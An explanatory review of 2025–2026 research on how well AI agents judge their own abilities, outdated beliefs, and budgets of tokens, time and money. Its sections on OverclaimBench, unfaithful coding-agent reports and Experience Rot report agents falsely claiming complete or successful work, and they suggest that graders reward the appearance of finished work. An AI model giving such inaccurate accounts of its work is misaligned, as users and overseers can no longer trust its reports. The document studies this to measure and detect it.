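The profits rose mostly because models became more cautious, since their discrimination improved only slightly. If a model accepts a share a of the tasks it can solve and a share b of those it can't, its average profit per offer in dollars is

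(a − b) / 2

Accepting everything gives a = b = 1 and a profit of zero. Suppose the model instead takes only the offers it is most confident about, say 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the others. It then earns 20 cents per offer, even though it ranks the tasks as before. So lowering every estimate can improve decisions without adding any information, as long as the estimates already discriminate a little between the two kinds of task.

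Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' choices were mostly reasonable given their own estimates. Each model accepted offers above a fairly consistent level of confidence, and its choices were close to those that would maximize expected utility for a slightly cautious decision-maker. The losses came from estimates that were too high. At an estimated 80% chance of success, a job has an expected profit of 60 cents, but if the real chance is 50%, the average profit is zero.

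The third experiment used 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is similar to SWE-bench Pro but easier. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models could make up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated their chance of success after each one. They rarely ran out of calls, so little of the error can be explained by optimism about the remaining budget, which other experiments isolate. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the rest.

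During a run, the Sonnet models' discrimination (their ability to distinguish tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail) first improved and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. It rose more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, but eventually became nearly as high. Asking for an estimate early in a run would have been more useful than asking near the end.

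These results seem to conflict with those of Kaddour and colleagues, who saw confidence fall during a run. This may be because Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent to judge itself, while Kaddour and colleagues showed the transcript to a separate agent and told it to look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so it's hard to be sure.

People are often overconfident too. Barkan and colleagues had no human results for their coding tasks, but they cite work by Cash and colleagues on trivia and interpreting hand-drawn pictures, in which language models judged their own chances of success about as accurately as people did, or more accurately.

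### False claims of finished work

An agent's final report is another kind of statement about its own performance, and often the only one its user reads. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test that compares such reports with what agents did. The test has five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job has one to four planted defects. All the files for a job fit within the amount of text every model can consider at once, so any of the agents could have read everything.

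Smyth and colleagues tested agents built on 12 models, usually with 20 runs per job. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line found nowhere else. Even so, agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent's report was misleading because it either described the review as complete or didn't mention the gap.

| What happened in the run | Runs | Planted defects missed |
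|---|---|---|
| The agent read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| It falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| It left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| It left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Only the 409 false claims are overclaiming in the strict sense, because they report work that never happened. The other misleading reports omit what wasn't done. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports, at 59.0% of its incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96.2%. All of Claude Opus 5's misleading reports were explicit false claims, whereas Grok 4.6 seldom made such claims but usually didn't mention that its work was incomplete.

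Runs in which the agent falsely claimed its work was complete missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that covered every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the others, so the misses came mainly from evidence the agents hadn't read in full, not from the false claims. Runs in which the agent admitted a gap missed even more defects, but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest.

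In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents. Requiring delegation increased the number of complete reviews, but agents still claimed that 50.3% of the remaining incomplete reviews were complete.

These rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. There were only five jobs, and they were deliberately demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Smyth and colleagues also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results worse.

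### Mistaken beliefs and misleading reports

An agent can mislead its reader in good faith by reporting a mistaken belief. OverclaimBench can't show whether a misleading report arose this way, because its definition ignores intent. An agent that falsely claims to have read every file may have lost track of which ones it read, or training may have taught it to end reviews with that claim regardless of what it did. In both cases, the evidence against the claim was already in its context.

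The inflated forecasts look more like mistaken beliefs than a show of confidence, because models in Barkan and colleagues' job experiment acted on their estimates and lost money as a result.

Real coding sessions contain errors of both kinds. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from such sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Of 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated how well the work had succeeded. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that this ensured the tables would exist. But the routine it relied on discarded every command because each began with a comment. The agent had made the change but hadn't tested it, so a mistaken belief is enough to explain the report.

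Only 3.8% of the retracted claims misdescribed the agent's own actions, which is the error closest to overclaiming. In one case, the agent reported adding an explanatory pop-up in seven places, but for one of them, a chart button, it had imported the pop-up's code and never displayed it. These percentages cover only errors that users caught, and users can catch a broken program more easily than a file nobody opened.

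Severe cases are much rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. This is compatible with the 37% found by Yang and colleagues, which includes any report with at least one unsupported claim, however minor.

Giving the transcript to a fresh copy of the same model and asking which files the agent had opened could help distinguish mistaken beliefs from misleading reports. If the copy answers correctly, the model can work out the truth from the transcript, so the false report needs another explanation, such as a habit from training or a failure to look back. If the copy is also wrong, the agent probably made an honest mistake.

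Comparing a report with the transcript catches false claims of either kind. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in reports, it caught 59.7% of them. With a procedure based on the types of error they had catalogued, it caught 87.0%, and the share of its alarms that were correct rose from 78.8% to 90.9%. If it had only become more suspicious, it would have raised more false alarms, so the detailed instructions seem to have improved its judgment. Kaddour and colleagues couldn't establish the same improvement for their more general request to find bugs.

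### Why models guess

Factual questions offer a simpler test of whether a model knows its limits, because it can decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of this kind run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It asks difficult questions about subjects such as law, health and software, and models can't look anything up. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than a wrong answer. The guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is

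i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of wrong answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of questions the model declined. Correct answers don't appear in the formula. The rate is the share of questions answered wrongly among all those the model failed to answer correctly.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

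A rate of 50% means that a model gives wrong answers to half of the questions it doesn't get right, not that half of its answers are wrong. Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. The published scores for Opus 5.5 imply that it gets about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus gets more questions right, but about one in five of its answers is wrong, compared with about one in fourteen for Carbon.

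Jackson and colleagues adopt an explanation from Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that models keep guessing because most benchmarks reward it. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. On 1,000 questions where a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns about 100 points and produces about 900 false answers. An honest model that declines them all scores 0. Developers who train and choose models by such scores will favour the one that guesses.

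A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If each one costs λ points, a guess is worth

p − λ(1 − p)

on average, which is positive only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9 points, only when it is more than 90% sure. The AA-Omniscience index uses a penalty of 1, so the model that guessed on all 1,000 questions would lose 800 points.

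There are good objections to penalising every error. Artificial Analysis (2025) accepts that attempts which might fail are useful in some work, such as writing new software features. A programmer who can test a suggestion in seconds loses little if it's wrong. A penalty can also give a high rank to a model that knows very little. In the 2025 results, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36. On one of the firm's later leaderboards, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guessing rate, at 1%. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced its current overall index, which counts accuracy and guessing separately and gives accuracy twice the weight.

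A penalty also doesn't correct a model's confidence. The job offers in Barkan and colleagues' experiment used this scoring, with $1 for success and −$1 for failure, and models still accepted too many jobs because they overrated their chances. A model that is 80% sure of an answer with a 30% chance of being right will give that answer under either scoring rule. The job offers only changed the rewards described in a prompt, while Kalai and colleagues' argument is about how scoring shapes models over time, so this result doesn't refute it. A direct test would train otherwise identical models under the two rules and compare how often they guess.

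Smyth and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for overclaiming, though they didn't test it. If the people or programs that grade an agent can't see what it did, a confident summary may earn a better grade than an honest admission of failure, and training will then reward the appearance of finished work. OpenAI blamed such graders for false claims by its o3 model. It later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but in OverclaimBench they were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

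### Are newer models better calibrated?

Capability has improved much faster and more consistently than calibration. In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, Claude models became steadily less overconfident as they became more capable, but Llama and GPT models did not. Smyth and colleagues found that, within the Claude and GPT families, when a review was incomplete, more capable models were just as likely as less capable ones to give a misleading report.

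Guessing rates have recently gone up in two product lines. OpenAI's rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's rose from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon, although Carbon also answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly. Some models had higher rates in late 2025, including GPT-5 at 81% and Grok 4 at 64%. Artificial Analysis has since replaced part of the question set, so the old and new rates aren't directly comparable, though they suggest some progress over the year.

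OpenAI's own figures show a clearer improvement. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the company put the hallucination rate at 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, after publishing 12.2% and 4.2% earlier the same day. OpenAI's figures come from a different measure, so the same model can have a rate of 2% on one test and 50% on another.

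A model's overconfidence can also decrease without the model getting better at telling which tasks it will fail. This happens if a later version solves more tasks but makes the same predictions. Guessing rates are hard to compare between versions too, because as a model learns more facts, the questions it still can't answer become a different and probably harder set.

The models in the forecasting experiments are also several generations old. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 may well predict their own success better than GPT-5.2 Codex or Claude Opus 4.5 did, but their higher scores on capability tests don't show that they do. A fair comparison would give each model tasks it solves about half the time, as Barkan and colleagues did with their job offers, and leave its usual reasoning switched on.

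## Experiments on outdated and false beliefs about the world

An agent that judges its own skill well can still fail because its beliefs about the world are wrong. This can happen in four ways. A fact may have changed after training, as when a model names a chief executive whose successor started after its training data ended. A stored memory may be out of date, as when an assistant recommends steakhouses to a user who has since become vegetarian. The agent's surroundings may change during a run, as when it reads that a flight costs £80, spends ten minutes comparing hotels and then promises that price after the airline has raised it. Finally, an agent may ignore other actors, as when it plans to win an auction with a bid of £200 without considering what anyone else will bid.

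Each error needs its own test because the remedies differ. An agent can use a web search to find out who the new chief executive is, but not what a rival bidder intends to do. Some agents have also mistaken real systems for simulated ones. That error is known from incident reports, and these experiments don't cover it.

### Facts that changed after training

A model's training data end at a cutoff, usually months before anyone uses it. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models generate research ideas, gives a cutoff of August 2025 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI released that model in March 2026, so its knowledge was about seven months old at release.

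In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested how well web search makes up for models' outdated knowledge. They collected 225 facts that had changed since February 2026, after the latest reported cutoff of any model they tested. The facts covered areas such as sport, finance and drug labels. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, got 23% of open questions right. With search, 93.5% of its answers were correct.

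Many of the remaining errors occurred when a model didn't open any of the pages it found. In one test, Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. In 53.6% of its searches, Luna answered from the short extracts in the results.

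Walters and colleagues then gave seven model configurations identical search results. Answers that relied on extracts alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. The models chose when to open a page, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap. A more direct test put the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt for 50 claims about sport. Gemma 4 31B had endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself, but never with the page in the prompt. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, improved only from 16 errors in 49 claims to 8.

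To study why a model might ignore a page it has been given, Walters and colleagues wrote prompts that contained both a line naming a footballer's old club and a page naming his new one. They then estimated which club the model favoured at each layer of its processing. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the new club was ahead in some of the later layers before the old club overtook it in the last few, so the page had affected the model's processing even though it didn't determine the answer.

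Search results also contain pages that disagree with each other. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh et al., 2026) measured how this affects accuracy on 144 questions. GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8% correctly when it saw only the right evidence. Adding outdated pages lowered accuracy to 64.6%, and adding a mixture of outdated pages and pages that answered a slightly different question lowered it to 55.6%. When the mixture also included fabricated pages and old claims with new dates, and the model couldn't see any web addresses, accuracy fell to 34.0%. The amount of distracting text was similar each time, so its content caused most of the drop.

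Trusting the newest page is therefore a poor rule. It screens out old pages with accurate dates, but fails when someone republishes an old claim or when a newer page answers a different question.

### Memories that have expired

Web search is little help when the outdated fact concerns the user. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has to notice when the user's circumstances change, and people rarely say which memory is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 such conflicts. In one, a user says that he enjoys cycling to work every day, and months later mentions that he broke his leg playing basketball. The second remark should change any advice about his commute, even though it doesn't contradict the first. Unrelated conversations surround the two remarks and bring the history to as much as 150,000 tokens.

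Each conflict has three queries, for a total of 1,200. The first tests whether the model notices the change, by asking directly whether the user still cycles to work. The second tests whether it rejects a false premise, by asking for a bike maintenance plan and claiming that the user rides every day. The third tests whether it acts on the new state, by asking for a commuting plan without mentioning the bike or the injury.

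| System | Notices the change | Rejects the false premise | Acts on the new state | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| LightMem, a memory system | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM, a prototype | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini scored 55.2%, the best of any existing system, and newer models may do better. Its results show that a model can answer a direct question correctly and still accept the outdated belief when a request assumes it. This matters because ordinary requests contain many assumptions. Gemini noticed 92% of changes when both remarks concerned the same fact, such as the user's home city, but only 69% when it had to infer that one change affected something else.

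LightMem, which stores notes about past conversations and looks up relevant ones before answering, often retrieved an update but failed to use it. It retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the queries that assumed the old state, but answered 99.0% of those queries wrongly. When it stored a new note, it often found the old one it conflicted with, but marked only 3.3% of these old notes for updating. Both versions stayed in memory, with nothing to show which was current.

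Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM, which resolves conflicts between old and new information when the new information arrives. It looks for older memories that the change might affect, even indirectly, and marks each one as current, outdated or uncertain. It raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly by noticing changes and rejecting false premises. CUPMEM acted on the new state less often than Gemini did, and it needs a predefined list of the kinds of facts that can change.

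Agents also remember how to use their tools. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, let six models complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail service and then silently changed one detail of the service. In one case, they renamed the calendar's field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". The agent's next request used the old name, although the tool's current definition listed the new one. The service accepted the request and saved a meeting without participants, and the agent reported that it had scheduled the event.

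When the service's documentation was complete, agents new to the task succeeded 88–100% of the time, depending on the kind of change. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 26–49% of the time, and in 347 of their 348 failures they told the user that the task was done. Experienced agents rarely looked anything up before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid. More practice lowered the success rate after a change, from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten.

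### Changes during a run

An agent can also miss a change that happens minutes after it looked. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that read in a shop's settings file that free shipping started at 100. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50. The agent still had the old file in its context, so when it was asked about an order of 60, it said the order didn't qualify.

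Liu and colleagues tested three models on 40 tasks each, changing a file as soon as the agent had read it. Without help, the agents answered 59 of the 120 tasks correctly. Alerting them that the file had changed raised this to 80, and requiring them to view the exact changes raised it to 105. A system called Concord either updated the old text in the agent's context or removed it and told the agent to read the file again. With Concord, the agents answered all 120 tasks correctly and used about half as many tokens as when they had to view the changes. However, Concord was built for this problem, and the tested version detects only edits made through one tool.

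*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) also found that showing an agent the new fact helped much more than reminding it to check. Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic appointment, and the location changed after the model had seen the original one. Without help, it succeeded in 0 of 16 cases. When the confirmation page reminded it to check and linked to the record, it succeeded in 2 of 16 and followed the link only once. When the page displayed the current location, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

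The same model did much better at approving insurance claims. The correct payment was

min(claim − deductible, current limit)

and the limit changed after the agent had read it. With a claim of £900, a deductible of £100 and a limit that falls from £1,000 to £500, for example, an agent that relies on its first reading would approve £800 instead of £500. Opus 5 looked up the policy again in all ten cases and approved the right amount each time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only one case, but got nine right when the approval page showed the current policy.

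Opus 5 probably did better partly because the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at approval, while the clinic instructions contained no similar hint. Kadu and colleagues didn't vary the wording, so they can't separate its effect from that of other differences between the tasks. They also ran each model only once per case and condition.

### Other actors

An agent may have no record to check when the outcome depends on what other people will do next. Ni and colleagues studied this in October 2026, mainly with the board game Diplomacy. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. They write their orders in secret, and a rules engine then carries them all out at the same time.

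After training on recorded games, Qwen3-8B predicted the entire next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it received every player's orders, and 20.8% of the time when it received only one player's. A single misplaced unit made the whole prediction wrong. More training data helped much less when the model received only one player's orders. When Ni and colleagues increased the data for a smaller model from 5,000 recorded turns to 320,000, its accuracy rose from 48.9% to 88.4% with all the orders, but only from 16.2% to 25.4% with one player's. On turns where units move, when the players' orders interact most, accuracy rose from 11% to 77% with all the orders but stayed below 2% with one player's.

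Ni and colleagues next tested whether plans that worked in a simulation also worked in the game. For each of 500 starting positions, a program that imitates human players chose the agent's orders, and a language model predicted each new board. A plan succeeded if the agent had at least as many supply centres after ten rounds as at the start. The researchers then replayed the same orders in the real game engine.

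| Simulator | Orders it received | Success in the simulation | Success in the real engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | The agent's only | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | The agent's only | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | All players' | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | All players' | 55.6% | 50.6% |

The agent succeeded 65.0% of the time when it played directly in the engine. The replayed plans did worse partly because they were fixed lists of orders, whereas the agent could respond to each new board. This doesn't explain why the plans looked twice as successful in the simulation. Most of that overestimate disappeared when the simulator received every player's orders, so it came mainly from wrong assumptions about the other players.

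In a further test, the agent considered up to 32 sets of orders and chose the one with the best predicted result. Its predicted gains grew with the number of candidates but its actual gains did not, which is consistent with the optimizer's curse. When the simulator knew the other players' orders, considering more candidates did win more supply centres. Extra planning therefore helps more when the agent can anticipate its rivals, but this ability is hard to provide. Larger models, longer histories and the players' negotiation messages all helped little.

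### What search, fresh observation and dated memory repair

New information helps only if the agent looks for it, recognises that it replaces an old belief and uses it when it acts. Xu and colleagues tested several remedies for outdated experience with tools, using both complete and incomplete documentation. The complete documentation explained every value, while the incomplete version might give only a priority range of 1 to 4, without specifying whether 1 or 4 was highest.

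| Added to the request | Success with complete documentation | Success with incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| An instruction to read the documentation | 99% | 25% |
| An instruction to check the saved result | 91% | 69% |

Search works when the answer exists and the agent has a reason to look for it. When the documentation was incomplete, every agent told to search did so, but the answer wasn't there. Where the instruction appeared also mattered. Putting it in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, lowered success to 29%, because agents followed it for the first task but almost never for the second. Telling agents that the service had changed and giving them a version number raised success only from 46% to 50%.

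Fresh observation can reveal a change that nobody has documented. An agent that sees that a meeting has no participants can tell that something went wrong, even if it doesn't know why. In these tests, checking the result more than doubled the number of calls to the model. This check also comes after the action, which is too late for a payment or an email that can't be undone. Those actions need a check immediately beforehand.

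Before making that check, an agent has to recognise that its picture of the present may be wrong. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that has a blind spot and is about to change lanes. An agent that only simulates possible futures may see several safe lane changes and go ahead. If there is a 10% chance that the blind spot hides another car, five independent simulations will all miss it 59% of the time. An explicit estimate of what is in the blind spot would show the 10% risk and give the agent a reason to look. Kumar and colleagues found that agents did better in text-based games when they could consult such estimates, though the researchers handwrote the rules for updating them.

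Dates help an agent decide which memories to check. If a fact changes at a constant average rate r, the probability that it has changed within a time t of being recorded is

1 − exp(−rt)

A price that changes on average once every 1,000 hours has about a 0.01% chance of having changed after six minutes, and about 11% after five days. An agent can use the date to work out how much time has passed, but it still has to estimate how often the price changes and act on the result, which agents often don't do. When Xu and colleagues recorded the service's version in the agent's memory file, outdated experience still lowered the agent's success rate by 20 percentage points, compared with 27 without the version recorded.

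### How closely scripted changes resemble real ones

Most of these experiments force a change at the worst moment, just after the agent has read the old value or learned the old method, so they measure how often agents miss a change that has happened, not how often they fail in ordinary work. An agent that missed every change to the price in the example above would still be wrong only about once in 10,000 tasks if it acted within six minutes of reading the price. Failures would be far more common in a system that relied on notes from last month.

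The changes are plausible. Xu and colleagues point out that priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces of Todoist, a task-list service, and priority 4 is the highest in others. But each of their tests, like each conflict in STALE, involves a single change, whereas real circumstances often change gradually or in several ways at once. Language models wrote the STALE conflicts and human experts reviewed them, but some of the inferences are debatable. In one example, a user accustomed to life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user has moved, but the user could have been on holiday.

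Scripts can also make agents look better than they are. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agents' own work on the first task with a hand-written record that included a check of the result, the agents' success rate after a change rose from 46% to 88%, because they copied the check.

Other benchmarks use more varied changes. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) schedules 26 changes to rules, tools and resources across 18 environments. These changes include new pricing plans at a cinema and replacement train services. In one task from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an agent fills in purchase orders while a manager sends new messages that make exceptions to rules the agent has already read. A designer still decides when each change happens and makes sure the task has a correct answer.

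Tests that use real facts avoid some of these problems, but they go out of date themselves. Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers for their questions and found that 86% of the errors were due to facts or web pages that had changed since the answers were written.

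## Experiments on budgets: misjudging compute, time and money

An agent with accurate beliefs about the world can still fail because it misjudges the resources a task will need. Its internal budget is the compute it uses to reason, which researchers usually count in tokens. Its external budget is the money, time or stock it commits when it acts. An agent organising a conference might use 50,000 tokens comparing hotels and then commit £8,000 to rooms. Comparing more hotels might save £500 but would use more tokens.

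### Predicting what a task will cost

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents partway through a task can predict their use of both tokens and resources such as money and time. It used five models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B) in four environments. Three have token budgets: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Search-R1, a set of questions that need several searches; and the coding benchmark SWE-bench. The fourth, Warehouse, simulates 24 weeks at an electronics distributor and limits spending, time and storage space.

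The agent first does the task with no cap while the researchers record the resources each turn uses. They then replay the run to the same model one turn at a time, showing it the work so far, the budget and the amount already used. At each turn, the model either gives a range for the resources the rest of the task will use or says that the task is impossible within the budget. Asking during the original run would have used tokens and so changed the total that the model was trying to predict.

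A good range has to contain the true cost (coverage) and be narrow (tightness). If the remaining cost turns out to be R and the range runs from L to U, the score is

1 − (U − L)/R

when the range contains R, with a minimum of 0. A range that misses R scores 0. Suppose the agent needs another 1,000 tokens. A prediction of 800 to 1,100 scores 0.7, because the range is 300 tokens wide. A prediction of 400 to 1,200 also contains the true cost but scores only 0.2. A prediction of 900 to 980 scores nothing, although it misses by just 20 tokens.

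Models that were good at the tasks weren't reliably good at predicting the resources they would use. On Search-R1, Opus answered the most questions correctly, 75.8%, but only 23.1% of its predicted ranges contained the true amount, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget prediction, where 1 would be a perfect match. This weak link depends on one model. In their published results for the three environments with a success rate, the correlation between success and the share of ranges containing the true amount is 0.44, but drops to about zero without Qwen3, which had the lowest success rate in all three.

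In all twenty pairings of a model with an environment, predictions were too low more often than too high. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones in the same environment.

Seeing more of the run didn't reliably improve the models' judgment of whether they could still finish. Gemini became much better at this on Sokoban puzzles, while Qwen3 became worse at it on SWE-bench. On runs that eventually failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They predicted success much less often only in the last fifth of the run.

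For external budgets, a simple rule often predicted total cost as accurately as the agents did. The rule assumes that spending continues at its average rate so far, so it predicts that a company that has spent $30,000 in the first 3 of 12 turns will spend another $90,000. Agents usually predicted the use of storage space more accurately than the rule, especially early on.

### Stopping runs that are going to fail

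Late warnings can still save compute. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model declared the task impossible would save 28–64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. False alarms in the table are the share of predictions, made during successful runs, in which the model declared the task impossible.

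| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

The savings are surprisingly large given how late the warnings come, perhaps because a single declaration is enough to stop a run and long runs use a large share of the tokens. On Search-R1, where runs last only a few turns, the rule saved almost nothing.

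Whether the rule is worth using depends on the value of a finished task. Suppose 100 runs cost £1 each and 40 of them fail. Halving the tokens used on the failed runs saves £20. If the success rate also falls by three points, the user loses three finished tasks, so the rule is worth using only if each task is worth less than about £7. The value of computation applies the same trade-off to a single step of reasoning.

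This signal seems more useful than the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured, which was about as common in good runs as in bad ones. One likely reason is that the models in Lin and colleagues' experiment could see how much of a fixed budget they had used. A spending cap would also end a hopeless run, but only after the agent had used it all.

### What training improved

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these predictions on Sokoban. It quickly learned to judge whether a task was still possible, and its accuracy rose from 25.5% to about 90% after training on examples with correct answers. Predicting the amount needed was harder. It took a further stage of reinforcement learning to raise the share of its predicted ranges that contained the true amount from 10.5% to 47%. The midpoint of a typical range was still 28% away from the true amount.

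Lin and colleagues conclude that the model could already judge feasibility and only had to learn to express that judgment, but that it needs better reasoning to give precise ranges. The first claim is less certain. An accuracy of 25.5% on a two-answer question is far worse than guessing, so the untrained model may have given the same answer almost every time. If so, training could have helped mainly by teaching it how often runs fail.

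Coverage alone can also give a misleading picture of progress. When trained to give ranges 1,000 tokens wide, the model included the true cost in more than 90% of them, but their midpoints were typically off by 170%. The skill also transferred poorly, with models trained on one task keeping only 17–36% of their score on another. The 47% coverage isn't a general ceiling, since coverage after training reached 57% for tokens on Search-R1 and 79% for costs in Warehouse.

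### Too much reasoning and too little

Agents also divide their reasoning budget badly between problems. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that reason at length about simple problems and too little about complex ones. On trivial problems, reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much text as models that answer directly, with little gain in accuracy. As reasoning gets longer, accuracy often rises to a peak and then falls.

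Models reason longer about harder problems, so comparing long answers with short ones can confuse the effect of length with that of difficulty. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) avoids this by cutting off each chain of reasoning at successive points and checking which answer the model has reached. It counts any reasoning after the first correct answer as overthinking, which is merely verbose if the answer stays correct and harmful if the model ends up with a wrong one.

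Harmful overthinking was common, and it came mainly from errors in logic or in reading images rather than in arithmetic. Some of it may be less serious than it looks, because a model that guesses correctly on a multiple-choice question and then reasons its way to a wrong answer hasn't lost any real understanding.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) generated 128 responses from each model and kept only the questions on which models differed by more than chance. It describes the same pattern of models finding the right answer and then abandoning it because of conflicting information or a faulty argument. Adding options to multiple-choice questions increased overthinking almost proportionally, even though most of the options were distractors.

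A model can write a lot and still explore each idea too little. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites measurements that Wang et al. published in 2025 on difficult problems, including competition mathematics. Models used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often, which is about 1.6 times as many switches per token. Wang et al. interpret this as giving up on promising approaches too early. Another possible explanation is that the wrong answers came from harder problems.

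### Estimating and controlling time

An agent can't tell whether it has been working for a minute or an hour unless something in its context shows the time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three recent agents 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. They asked each agent how long a task would take, then measured how long the agent took in a separate run with no time limit. In other runs, they told the agent how long to work.

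| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical forecast error | Stopped within 5% of the requested time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6× | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8× | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9× | 63% |

Most forecasts were too long, including 63% of Fable's, 66% of Astra's and 83% of Sol's. Older models made the same error. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that GPT-5's median forecast was about six times the actual time on tasks that took 1 to 90 seconds. GPT-5 also seemed to confuse difficulty with duration. In 11 pairs of tasks where the harder task was quicker, it correctly identified the slower one only twice.

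It may seem odd that agents overestimate time when the models in Lin and colleagues' experiment underestimated tokens. The two errors are compatible, because an agent's running time is roughly

t = n/s + w

where n is the number of tokens it writes, s is the number it writes per second and w is the time it spends waiting for tools. Suppose an agent expects to write 20,000 tokens at 20 per second, which would take about 17 minutes. If it actually writes 30,000 at 100 per second, it finishes in 5 minutes. It has then underestimated the tokens and overestimated the time. Garikaparthi points out that models know from their training data how long tasks take people, but not how fast they themselves run. A direct test would ask the same agents for both forecasts on the same tasks.

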